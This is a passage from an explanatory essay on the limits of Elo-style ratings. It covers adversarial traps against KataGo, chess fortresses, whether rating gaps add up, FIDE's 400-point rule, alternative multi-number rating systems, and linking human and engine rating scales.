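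The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, one newly trained adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more such training could make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. KataGo's training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, after these tests, and the win rates above don't transfer directly to them.

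### Average strength and worst-case strength

A player's average strength is its expected score against a given mix of opponents. Its worst-case strength is its expected score against whichever opponent does best against it. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock scores 50% on average against opponents who choose at random, but zero against one who always plays paper. Someone who chooses at random scores 50% on average against any opponent.

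An Elo rating reflects a program's average performance across its opponents. Suppose KataGo plays equally often against 1,000 opponents, and scores 99.9% against 999 of them and 2.7% against the adversary. Its overall score is 99.8%, a tenth of a percentage point lower than it would be without the adversary. KataGo's own rating graph uses about two million games between KataGo networks. The site says that the games involve a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but none of the games is against an outside opponent.

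A program's worst-case strength can improve while its average strength declines. The network that went through nine rounds of the arms race was harder to trap than the original KataGo network, but it lost 66% of its ordinary games against the original with equal search, a gap of about 115 points by the Elo formula. Ratings based on ordinary games would therefore rank the original network higher, even though it is easier to trap.

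Tseng and colleagues propose a worst-case standard that doesn't require perfect play. They call a program "human-robust" if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a substantially better result. An observer who knows the right moment chooses when the person takes over, but the person must find the right move without hindsight. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur can stop the attacks practically every time.

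Go players can express both kinds of strength in handicap stones. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favour, after months of studying the program. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought Shin might need as many as six. Shin won the last game by building territory and avoiding complicated fights, and afterwards doubted that the result could be repeated consistently. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that Shin said before the match that it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game. So the best human needed two extra stones in more or less normal play, while Pelrine could give a version of KataGo nine stones and still win with the trap. The two opponents were different versions of KataGo, years apart, but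 that is unlikely to explain a difference of eleven stones.

### Fortresses in chess

Chess has a milder case. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces sets up a position that the other side can't break into. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one in which White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything, while Black moves the king back and forth. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White. Its evaluation becomes correct only when the search gets close enough to the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies more heavily on a neural network, does no better.

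The essay's author built this position by hand, but also recalls meeting a fortress while solving puzzles with a friend. The two judged it a draw, and the engine marked their answer wrong. They then went through the engine's preferred line move by move and found that the position was a draw.

Stockfish's overestimate of a drawn position can turn a win into a draw but, unlike the Go trap, does not by itself lose the game. A player who could reach a fortress in every game would still score 50% and, by the Elo formula, have the same rating as Stockfish. There is no sign that anyone can do this. The positions are rare, and Stockfish still beats every human.

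A commenter on the essay explained why the flaw remains. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a test of many games between versions of the program, and recognising fortresses has historically added too little strength in those games to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it wouldn't be very hard to make a version that handled fortresses correctly but was slightly weaker overall. Because the developers select for average strength, a rare weakness can survive for years while the program improves. The essay's author suspects the problem is deeper than fortresses. People can also solve some composed puzzles that are hundreds of moves deep, because every move is forced, while engines fail because they search too many alternatives.

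### How much a rare weakness matters

Someone who wants to forecast ordinary games can reasonably ignore these weaknesses. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons arise in fewer than 0.1% of Go games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weaknesses before they did, although professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019. Training the adversary also took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, although an earlier version that took 7.6% already won 94% of its games.

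One commenter therefore objected to the claim that humans can beat KataGo. If a person could query a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen millions of times, and a program used the answers to find a way to beat him, the commenter would doubt that the person had beaten Carlsen. On this view, the 97% is a result between two programs, one of which was trained solely to beat the other.

That fairly describes how the weakness came to light, but the people who found it first did almost all of the work. Pelrine needed only some game records, and the people who followed needed only to learn the idea. They could also use it against programs that outsiders can't inspect, such as Tencent's FineArt. The rarity of the rings is little reassurance, because it is probably why the weakness survived. KataGo's practice games contained too few of them for it to learn to judge them correctly.

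It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The purpose-built opponents of the Xiangqi program JiangJun won only about 8% of their games, a much lower rate than in Go. But Go looked like a favourable case for the defender, since KataGo was far above human level, the adversary could only place stones or pass, and the defenders knew what kind of trap to expect.

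So a rating gap of 600 points is good evidence about games against opponents who resemble those in the pool. It doesn't rule out a loss to a player, however weak, who has practised against a copy of the program or learned from someone who has, as long as the program hasn't changed since. Carlsen would stop playing an opening after losing with it a few times, but a KataGo network doesn't learn from the games it loses, so the same trap keeps working until someone retrains the network.

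## Additivity: whether small gaps sum to a large one

The ratings failed for the Go adversary because it was part of a cycle. In a game without cycles, one could rank all the players correctly, but the gaps between their ratings could still be wrong.

Elo ratings need more than a correct order. They also need additivity, so that small gaps sum to large ones. If P_AB is A's expected score against B, and logit(p) is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), the condition is

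logit(P_AC) = logit(P_AB) + logit(P_BC)

This is Good's rule that odds multiply, written with logarithms. It matters because people who are 800 rating points apart seldom play each other, so a gap that large is mainly estimated by adding smaller gaps along chains of games between players who are closer in rating.

### A correct order with the wrong sums

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents. A scores 55% against B, B scores 52% against C, and A scores 90% against C, so the order is A, B, C. The first two scores put A 35 rating points ahead of B and B 14 points ahead of C. These gaps sum to 49 points, which gives A an expected score of 57% against C, but A's actual score of 90% corresponds to a gap of 382 points.

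No three Elo ratings can fit these results exactly. If the three agents meet equally often, the best-fitting ratings forecast 67% for A against B, 64% for B against C and 78% for A against C, and each forecast is off by at least 12 percentage points. If most of the games involve B, the ratings fit those games better and games between A and C worse. Lanctot and colleagues calculate that with ten copies of B in the pool, the forecast for A against C drops to 63%.

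In this example the ratings at least put the agents in the right order. Bertrand and colleagues constructed a family of transitive games in which even the order can come out wrong. In one of them, player 1 scores 55% against both of the others, and player 2 scores 95% against player 3. If each pair plays equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings put player 2 about 77 points above player 1, who beats player 2, and 231 points above player 3:

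| Pairing | True expected score | Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | 55% | 39% |
| Player 1 against player 3 | 55% | 71% |
| Player 2 against player 3 | 95% | 79% |

Player 1 could be someone who turns every game into a gamble at slightly favourable odds. This works against a strong opponent but wastes player 1's advantage over a weak one. Over the whole round robin, player 1 averages 55% and player 2 averages 70%. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) proved in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that with an even schedule and enough games, Elo ratings put players in the order of their average scores. Player 2 therefore gets a higher rating than player 1, and would do so with any score above 65% against player 3.

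This order would mislead people who use a rating gap to forecast a match between two particular players, because player 1 would be the favourite against either of the others. One could still defend it, because player 2 would collect more points in a tournament.

In Lanctot's example, agent A does at least as well as B against every opponent, whereas in the other example, player 1 does much worse than player 2 against player 3. Tang and colleagues proved that if the stronger player in every pair does at least as well as the weaker one against every opponent, Elo ranks the players correctly under an even schedule. The sizes of the gaps can still be wrong.

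### What favourites score in human chess

These games are invented, and real chess could be much closer to additive. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) compared the formula with 1.54 million FIDE-rated games played between October 2007 and August 2010. Favourites scored less than the formula predicts. Those 240 points ahead scored about 76% instead of 80%, and those 180 points ahead scored about 70% instead of 73%. Both results are what the formula predicts for a gap five-sixths as large. When Sonas multiplied every gap by five-sixths, the formula fitted the results well.

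This finding is evidence against the ratings but not against additivity. If every gap is 20% too large, their sum is also 20% too large, so the gaps still add up. Errors in individual ratings would also produce some of the shortfall, because a player with a very high rating is more likely to be overrated than underrated.

The shortfall later grew. Sonas (2024) found in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report for FIDE, that over the previous five years, players rated 200 points above their opponents had scored 68%, not the 76% the formula gives. Players rated about 1,000 had scored 19% against players rated about 1,400, not the 8% the formula gives.

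The report also allows a rough test of additivity. If gaps add up, the measured gap between two groups should be the same whichever opponents they play. Against opponents rated 1,400, players rated 1,000 performed like players rated 1,144, and players rated 2,000 performed like players rated 1,731. The two groups were therefore 587 points apart in these games, although their ratings differed by 1,000. When Sonas repeated the comparison with opponents rated 1,800, the gap was nearly the same, at slightly less than 600 points.

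The ratings were stretched less at the top of the list, where results between masters were closer to the formula, so a 100-point gap meant more there than at the bottom. An uneven scale can be corrected by moving ratings closer together where they are too far apart. In March 2024, FIDE raised every rating below 2,000 by two-fifths of its distance from 2,000, so 1,000 became 1,400 and 1,500 became 1,700. Sonas thinks the ratings stretched mainly because FIDE gave newcomers first ratings that were too low. The newcomers then took points from established players, who took points from others. In his simulation, the correction removed about two-thirds of the shortfall.

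Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, analysed 7.67 million games from January 2016 to April 2023, after adjusting the old ratings in a similar way. For games in which the two players' ratings averaged about 2,000, Milvang's counts of wins and losses give the following scores for the higher-rated player, averaged over both colours:

| Rating gap | Expected score by the formula | Actual score | Gap that fits the actual score |
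|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 63.2% | 94 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 74.3% | 185 |
| 300 | 84.9% | 83.0% | 275 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 89.6% | 374 |

The gaps in the last column grow almost in proportion to those in the first, as one would expect if small gaps add up to large ones. The actual scores are close to those the formula predicts partly because of the adjustment, so the proportions are better evidence of additivity than the scores.

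Milvang also estimated how steeply the chance of an outright win rises with the rating gap. The rise was steepest among the strongest players, least steep at ratings of about 2,150, and steeper again among weak players, a pattern Milvang calls a "mystery". A single steepness for all levels was still good enough to simulate tournaments.

For typical players, then, chess is roughly additive up to gaps of 400 points. But these figures are averages over thousands of players, and a few players like player 1 in the example above, who barely beats strong and weak opponents alike, would hardly change them. To forecast how one particular player will do against another, we have to assume that neither is unusual in this way.

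### Very large gaps and the 400-point rule

There is little evidence for gaps as large as the one between engines and people. In the older data, Sonas found that favourites 700 to 900 points ahead typically scored between 98% and 100%, in line with the formula. In more recent games, they did worse. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes Sonas's count of all games between January 2022 and April 2023 in which players rated 2,600 to 2,799 met opponents rated below 2,000. The grandmasters scored 192 points in 199 games, or 96.5%. Under the formula, that score corresponds to a gap of about 575 points, but every actual gap was more than 600.

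This could mean that very large gaps are smaller than the sum of the small gaps between them. But the grandmasters dropped only seven game points in total, and the games took place before FIDE's correction, when many of the weaker players were underrated. Better evidence would require a great many games, because the difference between an expected score of 99% and one of 99.5% is about 120 rating points, but only five game points in 1,000 games.

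FIDE doesn't rely on the formula for such large gaps either. For most players, it counts any gap above 400 points as 400, which limits the favourite's expected score to 92%. Sonas checked this rule against games with gaps of at least 412 points, where it affects the expected score. In 2010 and 2011, favourites rated 2,400 to 2,799 scored more than 95% in about 17,000 such games, so the rule gave them too many rating points. Without the cap, their expected score in FIDE's table would have been 96.1%, which was closer. In 2022 and 2023, similarly rated favourites scored 92.1%, almost exactly matching the cap. For lower-rated favourites, the cap fitted best throughout.

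The cap may have distorted the ratings Sonas studied. A reader of his 2011 article pointed out that strong players who score above 92% against much weaker opponents become slightly overrated, which would widen the spread of ratings. If so, the cap, which applies to large gaps, also causes part of the shortfall at moderate ones.

FIDE has changed the rule repeatedly. From 2022 until March 2024, it let a player benefit from the rule only once per tournament, to stop strong players from collecting points against weak opposition. In September 2025, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura won 11 games against opponents rated no higher than 2,250, earning 0.8 points for each, according to Chess.com's *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025). He needed the games to qualify for the Candidates Tournament. Since 1 October 2025, the cap has no longer applied to players rated 2,650 and above, a group of about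 70 grandmasters according to FIDE.

For these players, FIDE now uses its full table. In an example by Sonas in Friedel's article, a grandmaster scores 12.5 points in 13 games against opponents rated more than 735 points lower, a gap at which the table rounds the expected score up to 100%. If the grandmaster is rated 2,649, the cap makes the expected score 12 points, and the grandmaster gains 5 rating points. At 2,651, the expected score is 13 points, and the grandmaster loses 5 rating points for the same result. The 96.5% that grandmasters scored in practice is between the expected scores under the two rules.

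FIDE kept the cap for everyone in rapid and blitz chess. But under its *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024), a game no longer counts if the players are 600 or more points apart and one is rated above 2,600. These rules are compromises between accuracy, fairness and the wish to see grandmasters in open tournaments, so they are weak evidence about chess itself. Still, because of them, official ratings contain almost no direct information about how the best players compare with opponents 800 points below them.

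### Ratings with more than one number

If one number per player can't fit the results, one could give each player more. Bertrand and colleagues propose a disc rating with two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. Player i's expected score against player j is

P_ij = σ(v_i v_j (u_i − u_j))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds back into an expected score. If every v is 1, this is the Elo formula in other units. As long as every v is positive, the player with the greater strength u is the favourite, and the consistencies v only change the size of the gap for each pairing. A very consistent player beats weaker opponents more reliably, but also loses more reliably to stronger ones.

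Two numbers are enough to repair the example in which Elo ratings reversed the order. One solution is:

| Player | Strength u | Consistency v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

For player 1 against player 2, the log-odds are 0.068 × 2 × 1.47, or 0.2, which gives 55%. For player 1 against player 3, they are 0.068 × 1 × 2.94, again 0.2. For player 2 against player 3, they are 2 × 1 × 1.47, or 2.94, which gives 95%. So player 1 is the strongest but has a very low consistency.

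A disc rating can also be updated after each game. Both of its numbers move in proportion to how surprising the result was, as an Elo rating does. Consistency rises when a player beats a weaker opponent and falls when the player loses to one.

Bertrand and colleagues tested their method on tables of results between game-playing programs, including those from the spinning-top study. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The disc rating did better than Elo overall, most clearly in games with many cycles, such as Blotto and a simplified form of poker. In most of these tables, every program had played every other, so there was plenty of data to fit the extra numbers.

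Bertrand and colleagues also analyzed human games, 4.7 million between strong players on Lichess and 1.7 million from StarCraft II tournaments. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, every consistency was positive, so the fitted ratings contained no cycles. The StarCraft results looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Adding consistency to the rating at first made StarCraft forecasts worse, because it fitted chance results. They had to pull every consistency towards 1, the value at which the disc rating becomes an Elo rating, and the forecasts then improved only modestly. So the human games support the claim that chess is mostly transitive, but the evidence that it isn't additive comes mainly from programs and constructed examples.

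Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, is an older repair from 2018. In its simplest form, each player has an ordinary rating r and two further numbers, a and b, and the log-odds for i against j are

r_i − r_j + a_i b_j − b_i a_j

The last two terms depend on the particular match-up and can represent a cycle. mElo often forecasts worse than plain Elo, and *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) suggests that much of the problem is how mElo updates each player's extra numbers. After a game, these change in proportion to the opponent's, so larger numbers lead to larger changes. In the guide's example, one of two players wins 60% of the games, but with a high learning rate their extra numbers shrink towards zero and the forecast drifts towards 50%, however many games they play. In other cases the numbers grow without limit.

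Newcomers to an Elo system can all start with the same rating, but mElo may never reach the best fit if all players start with the same extra numbers. The guide recommends starting from random values and limiting the size of each step. Many different sets of numbers give exactly the same forecasts, so one player's numbers mean little on their own.

Vadori and Savani (2024), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, found that neither mElo nor the disc rating guarantees the right order in every transitive game. They keep a single number per player and change the results before calculating the ratings. Their method, hyperbolic Elo, takes the margin x = 2P − 1 and replaces it with

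φ(x) = tanh(βx)/β

If β is large, this function makes a narrow win count almost as much as a wide one. In Bertrand's example, setting β = 20 changes the margins from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.048, 0.048 and 0.050. Player 1's two wins then have nearly the same margin as player 2's one win, so player 1 gets the highest rating. Vadori and Savani proved that with a large enough β, this works for every transitive game without ties.

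The method gets the order right but distorts the distances. In this example, converting the ratings back into expected scores gives player 1 about 52% against player 2 and 100% against player 3, when both should be 55%. Player 2 gets 52% against player 3 instead of 95%. Vadori and Savani therefore also trained a neural network to learn the conversion from the data. In tables of results between programs, it picked the right favourite in 95% of the AlphaStar pairings and 97% of the Connect Four pairings, compared with 86% for Elo in both.

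### Why a simple rating often forecasts better

If Elo's assumptions are wrong, more complex rating systems should predict results better than Elo does. Tang and colleagues tested this on eight sets of results: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the board game Renju, the card game Hearthstone, and votes by people comparing answers from language models.

Tang and colleagues first checked whether the results fit the Bradley–Terry model, the additive model behind Elo's formula. For most of the games, they calculated one set of ratings from half of the results and a second set from the other half. They then tested whether the first set helped to explain the second half of the results better than the second set could alone. If the model were true, the first set shouldn't help. It did help, and similar tests on the remaining games gave the same result, so they rejected the model for all eight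 games.

That doesn't show how far from additive the games are, because with millions of results a test can detect a very small deviation. The model also assumes that nobody improves or declines, which is false for humans whether or not the gaps between them add up.

Tang and colleagues then had several rating systems forecast each game from the games before it. Their main alternative, Elo2k, gives each player several numbers and is closely related to mElo and the disc rating. Another, called Pairwise, keeps a separate win rate for each pair of players. They measured the average penalty for wrong forecasts, where lower is better and a forecaster who always said 50% would get 0.693:

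| Game | Average games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | – |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Elo's forecasts were clearly better than Elo2k's in tennis and StarCraft, about as good in chess, and worse in Go and Hearthstone. But TrueSkill, which also uses one strength per player and tracks the uncertainty in that estimate, forecast better than Elo2k in chess and Go. So in most of the human games, a single strength per player was enough for the best forecasts, even though the model behind it was false.

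The explanation is that a rating system can go wrong in two ways. It makes errors because its formula can't represent the true expected scores, and it makes errors because it is still learning:

total penalty = penalty of the best possible fit + cost of learning

A rating system with more parameters can fit the results more closely, but it has more to estimate. The chess data contained 184,920 players and about 11.6 million games. Elo had to estimate one number per player. Pairwise, which uses a separate win rate for each pair of players, would have required about 17 billion numbers, more than 1,000 for every game. Most pairs never played each other, so Pairwise can only predict 50% for them.

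Tang and colleagues also showed that Elo's update is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts the ratings slightly after each result to reduce the latest error. With N players, T games and suitably shrinking adjustments, the average extra error from learning the ratings as games are played is at most a constant times √(N/T). Quadrupling the games per player therefore halves this limit. The limit holds even if the model is wrong and the players' strengths change. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for Elo2k, whose updates can get stuck.

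With enough data, the richer systems forecast better, as they did for Hearthstone, where the 27 "players" were types of deck with thousands of games each. When Tang and colleagues kept only the 480 most active players in the Go data, Elo2k again did better than Elo. They also drew small and large samples of games from the same tables of AlphaStar and Blotto results, and found that which system forecast better depended mainly on the amount of data. Language models were an exception. They averaged more than 23,000 comparisons each, but Elo2k did no better than Elo because even its best possible fit was hardly better.

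The guide to mElo instead attributes such results to researchers using the richer systems badly. Tang and colleagues did start Elo2k from random values, but they didn't limit the size of its steps the way the guide recommends. Better updates might therefore narrow the difference, but they couldn't supply the missing results for pairs who never met.

### Pairs who never meet

Elo's good record covers only players who meet, because a forecast counts towards the average only if the game takes place. In the chess data, most games were between players within 20 percentage points of each other in the ranking. The guarantee on how much accuracy Elo loses while learning the ratings has the same limit, because it compares Elo's forecasts with those of the best additive ratings only for the games that people played.

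Tang and colleagues constructed an example in which adding up rating gaps places a weaker player far above a stronger one. Its five players have a clear order, with each doing at least as well against every opponent as anyone ranked below. Only four pairs play, one of which is players 1 and 2. In the other three, player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of their games, player 4 beats player 5 in 51%, and player 3 beats player 5 in 99%. In rating points, player 2 is 147 above player 4, who is 7 above player 5, while player 3 is 798 above player 5. Player 3 is therefore rated 644 points above player 2, and the Elo formula predicts that player 3 would score 98% against player 2, when in fact player 2 would score 60%.

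Adding the gaps gives the wrong result for player 5. Player 2 would also beat player 5 in 99% of games, a gap of 798 points, but adding the gaps through player 4 gives only 154. More data doesn't help. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games between the four pairs and estimated the uncertainty in the ratings, the ranges for players 2 and 3 were far from overlapping, and the order was still wrong.

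Results between these pairs can't reveal the error, because the ratings fit all four pairings exactly. The same is true of any chain of players who play only their neighbours, provided that nobody wins or loses every game against a neighbour. Each link adds one result and one new rating, which can be set to match that result whether or not the game is additive. Only games between players further apart in the chain can test the sum.

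## Rating pools: whether human and machine ratings share a scale

Humans and engines are connected only indirectly, through a long chain of games that is sparse in places. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, give Magnus Carlsen a rating of 2,831 and Stockfish 3,642. Under the Elo formula, that 811-point gap implies odds of about 107 to 1. The blog post *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* puts Stockfish 17 at 3,640 on the same scale as a street hustler at 1,800, a master at 2,200 and Carlsen. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) made a similar comparison earlier, between Carlsen at 2,872 and a restricted version of Stockfish 8 at about 3,150.

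The two numbers come from different lists. Carlsen's is from FIDE, which rates people on their tournament games against other people. Stockfish's is from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which rate engines on their games against other engines. On 19 April 2026 the CCRL had Stockfish at 3,652 and the engine Leela Chess Zero at 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The 208-point gap predicts that Stockfish would score about 77% against Leela, which anyone with the two programs can check. Neither list includes games that would test a prediction for Stockfish against Carlsen.

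Each list also has its own arbitrary zero point. If the CCRL added 300 points to every engine, Stockfish would appear to be 1,111 points ahead of Carlsen instead of 811, but the forecasts for games between players on the same list would not change. The CCRL ratings also come from faster games, played at 40 moves in 15 minutes, while FIDE's standard is 90 minutes per player, another 30 minutes after move 40, and 30 seconds for every move.

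### How games join two lists

To put both lists on one scale, someone has to find the number c that must be added to every engine's rating. Games between a person and an engine supply it:

c = person's rating + measured gap − engine's rating on its own list

Suppose a grandmaster rated 2,800 plays ten games against an engine listed at 3,000 and scores three points. A score of 30% puts the engine 147 points ahead, so its rating on the human scale is 2,947 and c is −53. If the grandmaster had scored two points, the engine would be 241 points ahead and c would be +41. The result of one game therefore changes c by 94 points and shifts the estimated gap between every engine and every person by the same amount.

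More games would help, but lopsided games help very little. If there are no draws, the 95% margin of error for a gap measured over n games is roughly

340 / √(n × E × (1 − E))

where E is the expected score. A hundred games between equals give a margin of 68 points. If the stronger player's expected score is 99%, the same precision takes about 2,500 games. No grandmaster is going to play 2,500 serious games to lose nearly all of them. By 2016, according to *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, almost a decade had passed since a person last won a game against a top engine. People do still play handicap games, in which the engine starts with less material, but turning such a result into an even-game gap takes a further assumption.

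The link therefore has to start with older or weaker engines that people could still sometimes beat, then continue upwards through games between engines. This assumes additivity at every step and that human players at a given rating stay equally strong over time. Ben-Moshe and Genesove's evidence from draws suggests that tournament players improved considerably after 2020 while their ratings hardly moved. If so, an engine rated 2,800 against the humans of 2005 would get a lower rating against today's players, and a link made in 2005 overrates, by today's standard, every engine whose rating depends on it.

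More games between engines can't correct an error in the link between the engine and human rating scales. Suppose an engine's rating is accurate to within 10 points on its own list, but the link is accurate only to within 100. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error for the gap between the engine and a human is √(10² + 100²), or about 100.5 points. Removing the 10-point error entirely would reduce that margin by only half a point.

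### Who plays whom

Even a well-measured link between the human and machine pools gives a single value for the gap between them only if rating gaps add up, meaning that the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. If they don't, the final ratings depend on who plays whom, as Hamilton and colleagues proved.

Their proof uses schedules in which exactly one chain of games connects any two players, so the final gap between two players is the sum of the measured gaps along that chain. When additivity fails, some pair of players can be connected by two chains with different sums, so the gap between them depends on the schedule. Mixing the two schedules can produce any value in between. If no games connect two groups, one can raise all the ratings in one group by any amount without worsening the fit. On many servers the pairings depend on the current ratings, and Hamilton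 and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ratings may never settle.

The mix of players matters as much as the schedule, as in Lanctot and colleagues' example with ten copies of one agent. Take an engine, a neural network that plays without search, and a human. Suppose the engine scores 90% against the network, the network scores 90% against the human, and the engine also scores 90% against the human. The direct result puts the engine 382 points above the human, but the chain through the network puts it 763 points above. Now let everyone play everyone equally often and add exact copies of one player:

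| Pool | Final gap between engine and human | Forecast for the engine against the human |
|---|---|---|
| One of each | 568 | 96.3% |
| Ten copies of the network | 732 | 98.5% |
| Ten copies of the human | 438 | 92.6% |

The true figure is 90% in every case. Copies of the same player score 50% against each other, so those games don't affect the fit. But with ten copies of the network, the engine and the human each play ten times as many games against the player in the middle, and the fit depends mostly on those results. With ten copies of the human, the direct result between the engine and the human has more weight.

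Engine pools contain many near-copies because successive versions of one program often play in the same pool. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) entered a family of bots on Lichess that take their moves from different layers of a single network. These bots played only other bots, and the weaker ones repeatedly played the same few opponents.

### One network with two ratings

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a striking case of one player with two ratings. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish would evaluate each legal move, using positions from 10 million Lichess games. The network plays the move with the highest predicted value, without searching ahead. In blitz games on Lichess, it reached 2,895, which is grandmaster level, when it played only people, and 2,299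 when it played only bots.

The difference is 596 points, or odds of 31 to 1. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, people resign hopeless positions and bots don't. The network had learned to rate every forced checkmate as a 100% win, so it didn't favor quick mates over slow ones and sometimes made aimless moves until it drew or even lost. The researchers used Stockfish to choose among clearly winning moves, but they suspect that the problem still hurts the network's results more against opponents who play on. Second, most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and a chess master who looked at its games thought bots might punish these more severely than people do.

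If the two groups' ratings have drifted apart, a single correction to all the bot ratings would fix the problem. If the network really is better at beating people than at beating bots, no correction would work, because additivity has failed. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having many different bots play people and checking whether they all gain about 600 points. Ruoss and colleagues entered only their largest network against people, because the games took so long, and they didn't pursue the question further.

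The network is an unreliable link between human and machine ratings because it was rated 2,895 against people but 2,299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs and fixed its scale by giving the network its bot rating. Stockfish 16, with 1.5 seconds per move, came out at 2,935. If they had used the network's rating against people instead, every program would have gained 596 points and Stockfish would be at 3,531. Comparing the network's 2,895 with Stockfish's 2,935 would make them look almost equal, although Stockfish was 636 points ahead in the tournament. Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of rating directly.

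Anchoring a rating scale to one player with a known rating is common. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind tied the ratings of its program AlphaZero to the published rating of a baseline program in each game, which in chess was Stockfish. Any error in a baseline's published rating carries over to every rating tied to it.

A bot's rating can easily be read as a comparison with people, even when the bot has played few of them. One chess network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reached a blitz rating of 1,493 on Lichess, above 51% of the site's players, but only about seven of its 55 blitz games (13%) were against people.

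### Stockfish is not one player

Engines also differ from people in that their owners decide how much they compute, which affects their ratings. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* puts Stockfish 8 at about 3,300 without restrictions but at about 3,150 when its search is limited to 21 half-moves ahead. Even with the same total computing time, an engine's strength can depend on how that time is divided. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish 16 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move and with 1.5 seconds for the whole position. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the total time is about the same, but the second version was 224 points stronger.

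Stockfish also has settings that weaken it, and researchers often use these to rate other programs. Stockfish adds random errors to its scores for the best candidate moves, with larger errors at lower skill levels (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026, *Mixture of Masters*). Under a time limit, its play also varies with the hardware and how busy the computer is. Two studies give very different ratings for the same levels. One column below lists the ratings that Junkin and Nathanson used to rate their chess-playing language model. The other comes from *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which measured Stockfish 18 on a laptop against two engines with published CCRL ratings.

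| Skill level | Rating in Junkin and Nathanson's table | Rating measured on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,203 | 1,658 ± 126 |
| 10 | 2,788 | 2,004 ± 112 |

The two columns use different reference points and may refer to different versions of Stockfish, so neither refutes the other. But a difference of 545 points at one level and 784 at another is too large to ignore. Junkin and Nathanson's model received a rating of 2,630, which they describe as grandmaster-level, though they caution that such ratings are not directly equivalent to FIDE's.

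Thinking time probably explains part of the difference. According to *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), the official tests gave Stockfish 120 seconds per move, far more than is practical for most researchers running thousands of games. Reducing its time from 10 seconds to 0.1 made little difference at low skill levels but a significant one at higher levels. The labels can therefore be badly wrong for high skill levels even if they are about right for low ones.

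Some researchers now treat an engine's rating settings only as labels. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) used Stockfish with 10 milliseconds per move on a shared processor, so the number of positions the engine examined depended on the machine. A request for a rating of 1,320 also produced 1,350, the lowest setting that version allowed. The paper therefore refers to three settings and claims no ratings for them.

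A more careful method is to fix the amount of search, so that a faster computer finishes sooner but doesn't play better. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) does this and tests the program against two strengths of Stockfish 13 at each search budget. It uses the rating from whichever opponent produced a score closer to 50%, because a lopsided score requires more extrapolation. At the largest budget, games against the two opponents gave ratings of 3,251 and 3,247. This is good evidence that the engine scale is consistent in this range, but it doesn't connect that scale to human ratings.

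### A machine on the human ladder

The simplest way to avoid a doubtful link between human and machine ratings is to let the machine play in the human pool. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) did this in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* with an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game. Two players expand their armies over a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's general. The agent had trained by playing against itself for seven days on four graphics processors.

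For two months from April 2026, it played on the game's public one-against-one ladder, where the site's matchmaker chose its opponents. It ran on a laptop at the same pace as everyone else, one action per half-second, and Straka and colleagues did not change it during that time. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. It won 82.0% of its games against humans. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings.

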